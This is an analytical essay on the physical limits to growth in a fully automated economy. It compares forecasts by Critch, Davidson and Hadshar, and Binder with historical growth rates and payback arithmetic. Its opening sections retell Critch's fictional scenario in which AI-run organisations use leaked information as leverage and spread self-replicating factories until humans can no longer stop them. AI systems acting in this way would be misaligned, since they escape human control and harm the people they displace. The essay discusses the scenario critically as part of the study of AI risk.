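# Physical limits on how fast an automated industrial economy could grow

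## What it would mean for an automated economy to double in weeks

In a fully automated economy, machines would do all the work of production, including making more machines. No such economy exists, but several writers have tried to estimate how fast one could grow, since a workforce made in factories can expand in a way that a human workforce cannot. Some expect output to double about once a year, while others expect it to double in days or weeks once technology has advanced further. Critics doubt that mines, power plants and factories can be built at anything like either pace.

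### The flash-economy story

The fast end of this range is called the flash economy, in which AI-run firms transform the economy within weeks or months, before people can respond. The phrase appears in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a post by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2021). The post tells several short fictional stories in which humanity dies out through the combined effect of many AI systems, with no single one to blame.

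On Day 1 of the flash-economy story, a company called CoinMart launches a digital currency. To encourage transactions, CoinMart also releases free software that bargains in ordinary language. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), programs that strike deals and earn money on their own. Five are running by Day 30 and dozens by Day 60. By Day 90 many of them can predict human institutions, including the stock market, very reliably, and over the next month their research programs design most of the industrial machinery they will later order. Some run anonymous news sites that leak true information about companies to make those companies more willing to deal. By Day 150 the DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company, and work on mines, factories and well-defended facilities begins within the first six months.

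Between months 6 and 12, one rich DAO hires about 100,000 carpenters and gives each team of ten enough robotic help to build a house in six hours. Together they build 10,000 houses a day, roughly the rate at which the world's cities were already growing. Robots gradually replace the carpenters, and by the end of month 12 the rate is 100,000 houses a day. Early in year two, three DAOs start to cover the Earth's surface with factories that build factories. Each factory takes around six hours to assemble and builds five more a day until its resources run out. Over a period of months, people realize that they can no longer stop the process, and it eventually uses up what they need to live.

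Critch gives no doubling time for total physical output and takes no position on how fast the story could play out in reality. His figures imply very different speeds. House-building rises tenfold in at most six months, so it doubles every eight weeks or faster, but that is only one product. A factory that builds five more a day becomes six factories after one day and thirty-six after two, doubling about every nine hours. At one hectare each, the descendants of a single factory would cover all the land on Earth within two weeks, so this rate can only describe a short local burst. The months that Critch allows for this stage also imply slower growth.

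A commenter who admired Critch's post objected that it assumes large parts of the economy always make the most efficient change available, when big firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can push back. The objection is fair, but it concerns how willingly people and firms would adopt the technology. A physical limit would hold even if everyone adopted it at once.

### Four things that can double

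In the first five months of Critch's story, deals multiply but almost nothing physical grows. CoinMart encourages the deals to push up the value of its currency. People who say that an economy has doubled may mean the number of transactions, the value of assets, gross domestic product (GDP) or physical output, which is the quantity of goods, energy and structures produced. One of these can grow rapidly while another does not grow at all.

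A hypothetical steelworks pours 10,000 tonnes of steel a day. On Monday it sells the day's steel to a builder. Overnight, investors hear that robots will soon run the mill, and they bid its shares up from $50 to $100. On Tuesday the mill sells its steel to an AI trading firm, which resells it to the same builder a second later. The company's market value and the number of steel sales have both doubled in a day, but the mill's daily output is still 10,000 tonnes.

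Official statisticians would ignore most of this. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, defines GDP in *Fundamental Concepts* (2019) as the market value of the goods, services and structures produced in a given period. Capital gains don't count as current income because they reflect changes in the prices of things that already exist. Sales between firms also cancel out in GDP. Gross output, a wider total, includes them, so it counts a tyre once when the tyre plant sells it and again in the price of the finished car. In 2007 US gross output was $26.2 trillion and GDP was $14.5 trillion. AI-run firms that split production into narrower steps and traded more often could raise gross output without making more cars.

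GDP itself is a better guide, but it depends on prices, and full automation would disrupt them. Suppose that half of all spending goes on manufactured goods and half on services that people perform. Over a year, factories double their output, the price of their goods halves, and the output and price of services stay the same. GDP in current dollars does not change. Real GDP, which strips out price changes, rises by about 41 percent under the index formula that BEA uses, even though physical output has doubled. The formula takes a value between the 50 percent increase measured at the old prices and the 33 percent increase measured at the new ones.

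In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, does not try to convert his forecast into GDP. He argues that goods would become exponentially cheap once machines made everything, and that military power and material abundance depend on how much gets built, whatever its price. Physical output is also awkward to measure, because adding tonnes of steel to kilowatt-hours requires a common unit, and the choice of unit affects the measured growth rate unless every product grows at the same rate. Still, construction times, ore and energy affect physical output directly.

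### The arithmetic and the record

If output grows continuously at a rate g per year, then after t years it is e^(gt) times what it was. Setting that equal to 2 gives the doubling time:

doubling time = 0.693 / g

At 3 percent annual growth, g is 0.03 and output doubles in about 23 years. If output instead doubles every four weeks, it doubles thirteen times in a 52-week year. Then g is 13 × 0.693, or about 9 per year, and output ends the year at 2¹³, or 8,192, times its starting level. A car industry growing this fast that made cars at a rate of one million a year at the start of January would make them at a rate of about eight billion a year by the end of December, or about one car each year for every person alive.

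No country has come close to doubling its real GDP, the closest stand-in for physical output with records that go back far enough, in a matter of weeks. The Congressional Research Service quotes the World Bank's description of China's growth as "the fastest sustained expansion by a major economy in history" and puts it at an average of 9.5 percent a year from the reforms of 1979 through 2018. At that rate, an economy doubles about every eight years.

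Small countries that strike oil have grown faster. Equatorial Guinea averaged 37 percent a year over a decade, growth the IMF called unprecedented (*Public Information Notice*, 2006). An earlier IMF estimate (2005) was 31 percent a year from 1995 to 2003. These rates imply a doubling time of 2.2 to 2.6 years. The IMF put growth in the boom's best year, 1997, at 71 percent, still short of a doubling. Guyana averaged 47 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, the highest rate in the world according to the IMF (2025).

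| Case | g per year | Doubling time | Output after one year (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 3 percent a year | 0.03 | 23 years | 1.03 |
| World economy, fastest doubling on record | 0.046 | 15 years | 1.05 |
| China, 1979–2018 | 0.09 | 7.6 years | 1.095 |
| Equatorial Guinea, the decade before 2006 | 0.31 | 2.2 years | 1.37 |
| Guyana, 2022–24 | 0.39 | 1.8 years | 1.47 |
| Binder's estimate for a fully automated economy | 0.69 | about 1 year | 2 |
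| A doubling every four weeks | 9.0 | 4 weeks | 8,192 |

The oil booms overstate how fast an economy can grow on its own, because outsiders supplied much of the capital. In 1998 Equatorial Guinea's current account deficit, the gap between what it spent abroad and what it earned there, reached 82 percent of GDP, and the IMF attributed this mainly to new oil-related direct investment. Unlike a small country, the world as a whole can't grow by importing equipment, so its own history is the closer comparison. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists the successive doubling times of world output since the year 0, based on estimates that the economist Brad DeLong pieced together. The shortest is 15 years, for the doubling that ended in 1975.

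A four-week doubling would be nearly thirty times as fast as Equatorial Guinea's growth and almost two hundred times as fast as the world economy's fastest growth. A one-year doubling would still be fifteen times as fast as the world economy has ever grown. These comparisons don't prove that either rate is impossible, because all the historical figures come from economies that needed human workers. But since neither rate has a precedent, the case for them has to rest on how machines are made.

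### Levels, rates and ceilings

The fast growers also slowed down. An IMF staff statement, *Guyana* (2025), projected that the country's economy would grow by about 10¼ percent in 2025, less than a quarter of the earlier pace. In Equatorial Guinea, oil and gas output declined, and the IMF (2015) reported that the economy had shrunk by about half a percent a year between 2010 and 2014. Opening an oilfield raises output to a higher level. This looks like a very high growth rate while output is rising, but the growth doesn't sustain itself, because an oilfield doesn't produce more oilfields.

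Werker (2012) lists the countries that averaged growth of at least 10 percent a year over eight years. His explanations include oil, recovery from war, market reforms and money from abroad, all of which can run out. NBER's *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* summarises findings by the economists Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers that a country's growth rate in one period is a poor predictor of its rate in the next, and that China's run of fast growth had already lasted three times as long as a typical one.

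Forecasts about automation contain both one-time gains in output and repeated doubling, which are easy to confuse. In the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue that AI systems directing human workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, and that robot factories could then copy themselves about once a year. A tenfold rise over three years and four months has the same average growth rate as a yearly doubling. But growth from better direction of a fixed number of workers would end after the tenfold gain, while yearly doubling, if it continued, would raise output about a thousandfold in ten years.

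A limit on how fast an economy can grow also differs from a limit on how large it can get. Suppose that energy or land capped output at 1,000 times today's level. An economy that doubled every year would reach the cap in about ten years, and one that doubled every four weeks would reach it in about forty weeks, so knowing the cap tells us very little about how fast output would grow. A long construction time, such as three years for a power plant, slows growth from the first day, however much land and ore remain. Davidson and Hadshar's research note *The Industrial Explosion*, which they describe as rough, therefore estimates how quickly robots could double separately from how many robots the Earth could support.

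Binder argues that slow adoption of AI by firms would at worst postpone an industrial explosion, and that a delay of a few years is negligible compared with the uncertainty over when the technology arrives. Binder is right that a delay wouldn't change the growth rate once growth starts. But it matters more for a flash economy, which by definition leaves people no time to respond, because a few years of slow adoption would give them some.

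### Why workers are the brake today

Growth of even 10 percent a year is rare. The argument that an automated economy could nonetheless double in a year, or even in weeks, rests on how much output an extra machine adds. In a workshop with ten machinists, an eleventh lathe adds a little, perhaps as a spare when another breaks down. A twentieth adds almost nothing, since nobody is free to run it. Extra factories would likewise stand empty, which is how Binder explains why the United States consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and spends most of the rest on replacing worn-out capital. A country can train its workers better or move them from farms to industry, but it cannot manufacture more workers.

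In a fully automated economy, a factory that buys ten more lathes can also buy ten more robots to run them, and robot-run factories make both. The economy can therefore double its workers along with its machines, and as long as ore, energy and land hold out, twice the inputs make twice the output. That output can go back into more machines and robots, so growth compounds without new inventions. As Binder points out, standard growth theory assumes that workers can't be built, which is how it concludes that the richest economies can keep growing only through new ideas.

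Doubling in weeks depends on automating all or nearly all work, physical as well as office work. Binder concedes that current AI systems are not close to doing everything people do, and reports that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. He expects automation of physical work to follow once mental work is automated, because people have long done skilled work through machines. Remote manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated through them. Those examples show that a machine under competent control can do delicate work, but they are weaker evidence that it can do every job in a mine or on a building site at a cost that makes it worth building.

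If the economy is fully automated, a shortage of workers no longer limits its growth. Its growth rate then depends on how long robots, lathes and the factories that make them take to produce as much as went into building them, which could be weeks or decades.

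## How quickly a robot or a factory repays its own cost

A machine's payback time is the time it needs to produce value equal to its own cost. A $100,000 lathe that adds $50,000 of value a year has a payback time of two years. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar use payback times to estimate how fast robots could double in number. They make one estimate from the accounts of American manufacturing and another from the price of a humanoid robot. Both assume today's machines, directed by cheap and abundant AI, and both are about a year.

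### American factories

The first estimate treats US manufacturing as one big factory that makes more factories. Its value added is what manufacturers' output is worth minus what they pay other industries for materials, energy and services. In 2022 this came to $2,668 billion, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product*, a series in the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Manufacturers' fixed assets were worth $5,464 billion, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, a data company's copy of the BEA accounts. Dividing one by the other gives the payback time:

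payback time = capital / value added per year = 5,464 / 2,668 = 2.05 years

Davidson and Hadshar print the two amounts as $5.4 billion and $2.6 billion, but evidently mean trillions. Their summary table also inverts the formula by dividing value added by capital, which gives a growth rate of 0.49 per year rather than a length of time. Neither error affects their answer of about two years.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year figure because it ignores human labour, which they estimate makes up very roughly half the cost of producing capital. Official data are roughly consistent with this. Excluding benefits, manufacturers paid $1,024 billion in wages and salaries in 2022, according to FRED's *Wages and salaries*, or 38 percent of value added. If robots cost as much as those workers did, the rest of the value added would take 3.3 years to pay for the capital. Davidson and Hadshar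 expect robots to be cheaper, and they expect running factories day and night to more than offset what robots do cost. They treat the time it takes to build a factory as a small correction.

The two-year figure comes from national accounts. Lowering it to a year or less requires a further assumption that AI management would cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. That factor is a guess based on gaps between people and between firms today. The best manual workers produce up to twice as much as the average, and top firms about three times as much. Multiplying the two gives six, but the estimate uses a lower factor because new factories are hard to build quickly. Some of the gap between firms also comes from better equipment, which good advice can't supply, and directing workers better doesn't make a furnace melt steel any faster.

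The calculation also leaves out most of what a factory depends on. New plants need ore and electricity, which come from outside manufacturing, so the two-year figure applies to the whole supply chain only if mines and power plants repay their cost as fast as factories do. Binder points out that expanding electricity generation takes a lot of capital. He and one other person suggested this approach to Davidson and Hadshar, so their result is not fully independent confirmation of his own forecast of a yearly doubling.

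### From payback to doubling

Factories with a two-year payback can double their total capital in less than two years, because new factories can start producing before the old ones have repaid their cost. Suppose a group of factories worth $100 million makes $50 million of new capital a year. If the owners store all of it and install it after two years, they have $200 million. If they install each year's output at the end of that year, they have $150 million after one year and $225 million after two. Installing it monthly brings the two-year total to $266 million, and installing it continuously brings it to $272 million.

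In general, capital K with a payback time of T years produces K/T of new capital a year. If the owners reinvest all of it continuously, then

g = 1 / T

doubling time = 0.693 × T

With a payback time of two years, the growth rate g is 0.5 per year and capital doubles in about 1.4 years. Davidson and Hadshar treat the payback time as the doubling time, which on its own makes their estimate of growth too slow. But the formula also assumes that nothing wears out and that new capital starts work the moment it is finished. If a tenth of the capital wore out each year, g would fall to 0.4 and the doubling time would rise to about 1.7 years. Construction delays would lengthen it further, so two years is a reasonable approximation.

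### The humanoid robot

For their second estimate, Davidson and Hadshar suppose that humanoid robots able to do any physical task as well as a person become available tomorrow. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. They multiply this by three because a robot can work day and night, and by two because AI would direct it as well as the most productive workers, which values a robot's work at $240,000 a year. Humanoid robots currently cost between $30,000 and $150,000 to produce, and Davidson and Hadshar assume $100,000. At that cost, a robot would pay for itself in five months.

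They consider this too simple, mainly because the price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. If a factory's owners spread its cost over ten years of production, the price of each year's robots covers a tenth of it. But if robots and factories are both to double within a year, the price of that year's robots has to cover a whole new factory, so the factory cost per robot rises tenfold. For a two-year doubling, it rises fivefold.

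How much this matters depends on how much of the robot's $100,000 price is factory cost, which Davidson and Hadshar don't specify. If factory cost is a fifth of the $100,000, the robot's earnings cover its higher price once the doubling time reaches about 13 months. The required doubling time rises to 19 months if factory cost is half of the $100,000, and to just over two years if it is the full amount.

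Building faster would also raise costs. A five-month doubling would require building factories in weeks, which they describe as a fiftyfold speed-up that may not be possible without new technology. They conclude that the two corrections raise the doubling time to between one and two years. They then lower it to about one year or less by assuming that half the cost of a robot currently pays for human mental work that AI would do almost for free.

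Before Davidson and Hadshar allow for AI, each method gives up to two years. Each then reaches one year by dividing by two or more for a gain that nobody has measured, which makes the agreement between the methods less impressive. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on the robot method, and their appendix ends with a looser estimate for the real world, "on the order of a few years". They cite solar panels, smartphones and electric cars as precedents, which have doubled about every two years. But those industries could draw workers and equipment from the rest of the economy, much as Guyana's oilfields did. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

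### Binder's six-week robot

Binder considers a robot that costs $30,000 and replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour. Working all 8,760 hours of the year, it does about $263,000 worth of work and pays for itself in six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar's robot does a similar amount of work, worth $240,000 a year, but takes five months to pay for itself, almost entirely because it costs more. If Binder's robot cost $100,000, it would take 20 weeks.

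In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the more technical series behind his article, Binder puts the current cost of humanoid robots in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. He expects mass production to bring it below $100,000, since robots use much the same parts as cars. Some models already sell for less than his $30,000 figure. *How much will robots cost in the future*, by RethinkX, a think tank enthusiastic about robots, lists the Unitree G1 at around $16,000 and 1X's NEO at $20,000. But Binder assumes a robot that matches a human worker every hour of the year, and he concedes that current models may lack the dexterity and intelligence to do this. RethinkX cites industry analyses in which a $20,000 warehouse robot pays for itself in under six months, compared with four weeks by Binder's arithmetic.

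Computers that replace office workers could repay their cost even faster. Binder estimates that an AI server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, could replace more than a hundred workers and repay itself in about a week. At a wage of $30 an hour, his figures give nearly three weeks. His figures also depend on an estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000.

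### Why output would not double in six weeks

Binder estimates that output would double every year, based on an input-output calculation that covers the whole supply chain. *The AI Industrial Explosion* later gives a faster estimate of a doubling every four to eight months. Output would double about every four weeks if all capital paid for itself in six weeks and its owners reinvested everything, but Binder doesn't expect such a flash economy.

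The six-week figure includes the cost of the robot but not the cost of the plant it works in. For every dollar that US manufacturers paid in wages in 2022, they held $5.34 of fixed assets and added $2.61 of value. On average, a worker paid $60,000 a year used about $320,000 of plant, and together they added about $156,000 of value.

If Binder's robot took over this job, the robot and the plant would together cost $350,000 and pay for themselves in 2.2 years. Even if the robot were free, payback would still take 2.05 years. If the robot tripled output by running the plant day and night, the payback time would fall to nine months, but that assumption is generous because many steelworks and chemical plants already run through the night.

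| What has to pay for itself | Cost | Value added per year | Payback time | Doubling time if all capital paid back this fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US manufacturing, 2022 | $5,464 billion | $2,668 billion | 2.05 years | 1.4 years |
| Davidson and Hadshar's robot, before corrections | $100,000 | $240,000 | 5 months | 3.5 months |
| Binder's robot alone | $30,000 | $263,000 | 6 weeks | 4 weeks |
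| Binder's robot with its plant, normal hours | $350,000 | $156,000 | 2.2 years | 1.6 years |
| Binder's robot with its plant, output tripled | $350,000 | $469,000 | 9 months | 6 months |

The first robots could repay their cost in weeks because they would take over jobs in plants that already exist. Their $30,000 price is low because the steel, motors and chips come from existing mines, mills and power plants, and the price covers only a small part of what those cost to build. But robots that doubled every six weeks would be 400 times as numerous after a year. Long before then, they would need more steel and electricity than existing plants could supply, and the cost of each new batch would have to include new mines and power stations.

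The robot's earnings would also fall. A robot is of little use without a machine to operate, such as a lathe, so its owner would have to accept much less than $30 an hour for its work. At $3 an hour, a $30,000 robot would take more than a year to pay for itself. *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2018), an IMF working paper, models an economy in which robots replace workers more readily than other capital does. In its benchmark case, real wages fall at first, and the owner of a robot that competes with workers for the same jobs would have to match the lower wage.

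Meanwhile, the robot's price could rise. Binder expects investors in the early boom to outbid everyone else for machinery, and machine tools to be in particularly short supply. If the price of a robot doubled and its hourly earnings halved, its payback time would rise from six weeks to 24. Investors would then earn more by buying lathes or power plants, and would keep switching until an extra dollar earned about the same return wherever they put it. From then on, growth would depend on the payback time of the whole capital stock.

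For the payback time to fall to six weeks, American manufacturing would have to add about eighteen times as much value per dollar of capital as it did in 2022. Even if every plant ran for three times as many hours, it would have to add six times as much value in each hour. Davidson and Hadshar thought a sixfold gain from better workers and better firms combined was too aggressive to apply to doubling times.

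### Whether the payback time would stay the same

Steady doubling requires the payback time to stay constant as capital grows. The Foundation for American Innovation's sceptical essay *The Limits to Explosive Growth* calls this a knife-edge condition. In the growth model it criticises, output is proportional to capital raised to the power α, and growth stays exponential only if α is exactly 1. If α is even slightly lower, each added unit of capital yields less output than the one before, and growth eventually slows.

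If α is only slightly below 1, the shortfall matters in the long run but takes a long time to do so. Suppose the payback time starts at two years. If α is 0.95, it reaches 2.2 years once capital has grown tenfold and 2.8 years after thousandfold growth. If α is 0.8, perhaps because ore gets scarcer or some tasks still need people, the payback time after thousandfold growth is eight years, and the doubling time has risen from 1.4 years to more than five.

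## The fastest growth that known production methods allow

American manufacturing takes about two years to pay for its own plant, but that figure excludes the mines, railways and power stations that factories depend on. Binder includes these by calculating what each industry needs from every other and how fast they could all expand together. He estimates that they could double every year. His faster estimate, a doubling time of four to eight months, assumes methods, some dating from the 1940s, that are better suited to machines.

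### What an input-output table contains

A carmaker buys steel, glass, tyres and electricity. The steelmaker buys ore, coal and electricity, and the power company buys fuel and steel. An input-output table records these purchases in a grid, with a column for each industry and a row for each product it buys. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In the United States, the Census Bureau asks businesses every five years what they buy, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) turns the answers into tables. The work takes years, and the latest full set covers 2017.

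Dividing each of an industry's purchases by the value of its output gives a recipe, such as how many cents' worth of aluminium, power and machining go into a dollar's worth of aircraft. With every industry's recipe, an analyst can trace any demand back through the whole supply chain. Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how quickly American industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

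These recipes cover only what an industry uses up. A car plant also needs presses and a building, which last for years. Separate tables list the equipment and structures that each industry holds, and growth depends mainly on these long-lasting goods. A plant can buy the steel for next year's cars next year, but someone must build extra presses before the plant can make extra cars.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which a set of industries could keep growing if they put all their output back into production. For growth to be steady, every industry must expand at the same rate, since a faster one would eventually run short of what the slower ones supply. The highest rate they can all sustain is called the von Neumann rate, or maximum growth rate.

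### A two-industry economy

Suppose an economy has only two industries, one that makes machines and one that generates power. Nothing wears out, and new machines start work at once.

| Needed per unit of yearly output | Power used up each year | Machines that must be in place |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-making | 0.1 | 1 |
| Power | 0 | 3 |

To make 100 machines a year, the machine works need 100 machines and 10 units of power a year. Generating that power takes another 30 machines. The economy therefore needs 130 machines to make 100 new ones each year, and if all of these go back into production,

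g = 100 / 130 = 1 / (1 + 0.1 × 3) = 1 / 1.3 = 0.77 per year

doubling time = 0.693 / 0.77 = 0.90 years, or 10.8 months

Growth at this rate also requires that 77 of every 100 new machines go to the machine works and 23 to the power plants. If the owners sent all 100 to the machine works, the works would have twice as many machines but no power to run the new ones, so output would stay at 100 a year.

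The machine works alone would double in 8.3 months. The power plants add two and a half months because generating power requires so many machines, even though making a machine takes only a tenth of a unit of power. The power plants also limit how much improvements in machine-making can speed up growth. If the machine works needed half as many machines, g would rise to 1/0.8, or 1.25. If the machine works needed none, g would be 1/0.3, or 3.3, and the economy would still take two and a half months to double.

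Prices can keep the mix right. Suppose a unit of power sells for 2.31 times the price of a machine. For every dollar's worth of machines it holds, a machine factory makes another dollar's worth and spends 23 cents on power, a return of 77 percent. A power plant earns $2.31 for every three dollars' worth of machines it holds, which is also 77 percent. Investors then have no reason to favour one industry over the other, and the return in both equals the growth rate.

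### From two industries to 398

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the same reasoning to the American economy. For each product,

output = amount used up in production + replacement of worn-out capital + additions to capital

or, in symbols,

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists each industry's yearly output. A lists the inputs each industry uses up, D the capital it must replace each year, and B the capital it must have in place, all per dollar of output. No output goes to consumers or foreign buyers. A standard theorem about matrices guarantees a single highest growth rate g and a single mix of outputs that can sustain it. For the two-industry economy, where D is zero, the equation reduces to 1 = 1.3g.

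Binder takes the recipes from the 2017 tables. His article mentions 402 industries, but his calculation uses only the 398 that appear in the tables both as an industry and as a product. For capital, he uses BEA's estimates of the equipment and structures that private firms own. These cover about 60 types of asset, and he matches each type with the industry that makes it, such as metalworking machines with the machinery industry and warehouses with construction. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value a year, and structures lose 2 to 4 percent. Since private industry also depends on public roads, water systems and power companies, he adds about $7 trillion for these, bringing the total capital stock to about $34 trillion.

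If robots and AI worked for free and plants kept their present hours, g would be 0.61 per year and output would double in 1.1 years. The two-year payback time for manufacturing implies a slightly lower rate of 0.5. Including the rest of the supply chain therefore doesn't slow growth the way the power plants do in the two-industry example. One reason is that Binder's economy has a mix of industries chosen for fast growth, while the manufacturing figure covers all existing factories, including those that make biscuits and furniture.

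### Running the plants for longer

An idle machine counts as capital but makes nothing. Running every plant for twice as many hours would halve the capital needed for each unit of output, although a tonne of steel would still take the same ore and coal. Binder compares four levels of utilisation, based for manufacturing on a Census Bureau survey of plant capacity:

- At current utilisation, plants run as they did when surveyed.
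- At full production, they keep their existing shifts but leave no machine idle during them.
- At emergency utilisation, they run day and night as in a war, with realistic stops for maintenance, tool changes and cooling.
- At 168 hours a week, they never stop.

With free labour, g rises from 0.61 at current utilisation to 0.77 at full production, 0.85 at emergency utilisation and 1.38 at 168 hours a week. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between 0.85 and 1.38. Robots could change tools and make repairs faster than people, but cutting tools would still wear out and hot equipment would still have to cool.

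The survey doesn't cover mines, building sites or power companies, so he uses average working hours for those. Construction runs for about 40 hours a week and mining for 46, which leaves plenty of room for longer hours. Utilities already run for the equivalent of 140 hours a week. In the two-industry economy, quadrupling both industries' hours would raise g from 0.77 to 3.1, but quadrupling only the machine works' hours would raise it to 1.8. Longer hours therefore help least in industries that already run through the night, and power is one of the most capital-intensive of these.

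Machines that run longer may wear out sooner. Binder assumes that they lose the same share of their value each year however much they are used, which is more accurate for buildings and pipelines than for lathes. If wear rose in proportion to output instead, g would fall by about 0.025 at emergency utilisation and by 0.09 at 168 hours a week. Both changes are small compared with the gap of 0.53 between the two benchmarks, so the result depends far more on how many hours real plants could run.

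### Paying for robots and computers

Binder starts by treating labour as free, then adds two industries to the 398, one that builds robot bodies and one that runs data centres. His $30,000 robot works around the clock and replaces about four people who each earn $70,000 a year, so replacing a dollar of yearly wages for physical work takes about ten cents' worth of robot. Replacing a dollar of yearly wages for either physical or office work also takes about five cents' worth of data centre. No industry yet builds capable robots in large numbers, so he assumes that their inputs are 40 percent machinery, 30 percent electronics, 20 percent motor vehicles and 10 percent electrical equipment. He also assumes that robot factories need the same sort of plant as car factories.

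At emergency utilisation, these costs lower g from 0.85 to 0.79, and output doubles in ten and a half months. Robot-making takes up 1.4 percent of output in the fastest-growing mix and data centres only 0.5 percent. Most of the rest is heavy industry. Construction rises from 4.7 percent of output today to 19.5 percent, metal production from 0.6 to 6.7 percent, and machinery from 1.1 to 17 percent. A country that automated all its work tomorrow would have to build up these industries before it could grow at this rate.

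Binder also tests what happens if robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker takes ten times as much computing. At emergency utilisation, g falls to 0.46 and the doubling time rises to 18 months. At current utilisation, output takes just over two years to double. In his later article, Binder writes that a tenfold rise in these costs "would not impact the growth rate significantly", which is hard to reconcile with a fall in g of more than 40 percent. He may mean that growth would still be far faster than any large economy has managed.

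The tenfold case is not especially pessimistic either. It assumes a robot costs $300,000, close to what he thinks a humanoid costs today. The cost of computing is even less certain, because estimates of the computing power that matches a human brain vary so widely that his central figure could be a hundred times too low. In his results, as in the two-industry example, 1/g rises roughly in line with the added cost. If computing accounts for a third of that cost, as its share of the capital suggests, needing a hundred times as much computing would by itself stretch the doubling time to about three years.

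He also has reasons to expect lower costs. A self-driving lorry would be cheaper than a humanoid robot driving an ordinary one, and on tasks that AI can already do, such as transcription, the price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly from year to year. If that continued, a high cost of computing would slow the first few years of growth more than the later ones.

### The results with depletion and delays

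Binder also doubles the capital that mines and wells need, to cover poorer ores and the cost of replacing fossil fuels. He assumes that, on average, new equipment waits one month before it starts work and new structures wait six months.

| Growth rate g per year | Current utilisation | Full production | Emergency utilisation | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
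| With the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With depletion as well | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With delays as well | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Doubling time with everything included | 18 months | 15 months | 14 months | 9 months |

At emergency utilisation, the full set of costs brings g down to 0.59, so output doubles in 1.2 years. With plants running all 168 hours a week, g is 0.95 and output doubles in nine months. Both figures assume owners reinvest all output. The article gives a doubling time of 20 months if they reinvest only half.

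The assumed hours of operation affect g more than depletion and delay combined. Depletion and delay lower g by 0.20 at emergency utilisation, while moving from emergency utilisation to a 168-hour week raises it by 0.36. Doubling in nine months therefore requires equipment that never stops, and Binder calls this a theoretical maximum. Many manufacturers say that in an emergency they could manage the day-and-night operation needed to double in a little over a year.

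### Other countries

To check whether the American accounts give an unusually high growth rate, Binder repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using tables that divide each economy into 45 industries. Germany has the lowest rate, at 0.39 a year, which means a doubling in 1.8 years. Japan's rate is 0.50 and France's is 0.68. He excludes Ireland, at 1.14, and the United Kingdom, at 0.92, because their data are unreliable. The average of the other sixteen is 0.54, the same as the American rate in these coarser tables.

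The 398-industry tables give a higher American rate of 0.61. Binder explains that broad categories mix industries that need a lot of capital with others that need little, and he expects finer tables to raise the other countries' rates too. He found no reliable data for China, the country with the most manufacturing, but he expects a somewhat higher rate there because Chinese industry uses more labour relative to capital.

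The check is good evidence that the American result is typical of rich countries, but it can't reveal an error in the method, because every country's figure was calculated the same way. The two discarded results also show that errors in capital data directly affect the calculated growth rate. Multinational companies book profits in Ireland that they earn elsewhere, which makes Irish factories look far more productive than they are and doubles the calculated rate. An error a quarter as large in another country's accounts would be much harder to spot.

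### Methods that suit machines

Firms chose today's production methods when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap, and full automation would reverse both. In the third part of his series, Binder calculates how much faster output could grow if producers changed their methods accordingly, using only existing or past technology. He starts from a growth rate of 0.68, which assumes emergency utilisation, no time spent on permits and construction at the fastest speed yet demonstrated. It excludes depletion, which reduced the growth rate by about a tenth in the earlier calculation.

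The change he trusts most is to stop providing for human workers. When a mining company buys lunch for its staff, the accounts treat the lunch as an input to ore. Offices, payroll systems, locker rooms and drivers' cabs also exist because people work in or use them. He cuts the clear cases entirely, including offices, which account for the largest saving. Vehicles and factory buildings would still be needed without people but would cost less, so he applies a rough cut of 10 percent to them. Together, these cuts raise g from 0.68 to 0.88.

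Better management adds less. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 percent more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of this gap, the part explained by differences in management, research, computing and education. The rest reflects location, pricing and measurement error. He also assumes that half of any gain would come from saving labour, which would matter little once labour was cheap. These gains are far smaller than those in *The Industrial Explosion*, where better management cuts doubling times by a factor of two to four. Binder's estimate is based on some plant data, so it casts doubt on the larger figure.

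Producers could also build cheaper equipment and structures that wear out sooner. Suppose a $100 million building loses a thirtieth of its value each year and an $80 million one loses a fifteenth. At an interest rate of 5 percent, interest and wear cost $8.3 million a year for the first building and $9.3 million for the second, so a firm would choose the sturdier one. In an economy that doubles every year, money spent on a building could have grown elsewhere at a continuously compounded rate of 69 percent a year. Wear and lost growth then cost about $73 million a year for the sturdy building and $61 million for the cheap one. Binder considers a 10 percent saving on all equipment and structures conservative. His upper case uses a separate limit for each type of asset, but Claude, Anthropic's AI model, estimated these limits, and he acknowledges that no empirical figures support them.

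The fourth change is to use more labour and less capital. By his estimate, robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8 percent of the present wage. He uses a standard economic formula to estimate how far each industry would switch, and in half of them the capital needed per unit of output falls by more than half. But the formula is based on how firms have responded to small differences in wages, and he applies it to a fall of more than 90 percent.

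### Recipes from 1947

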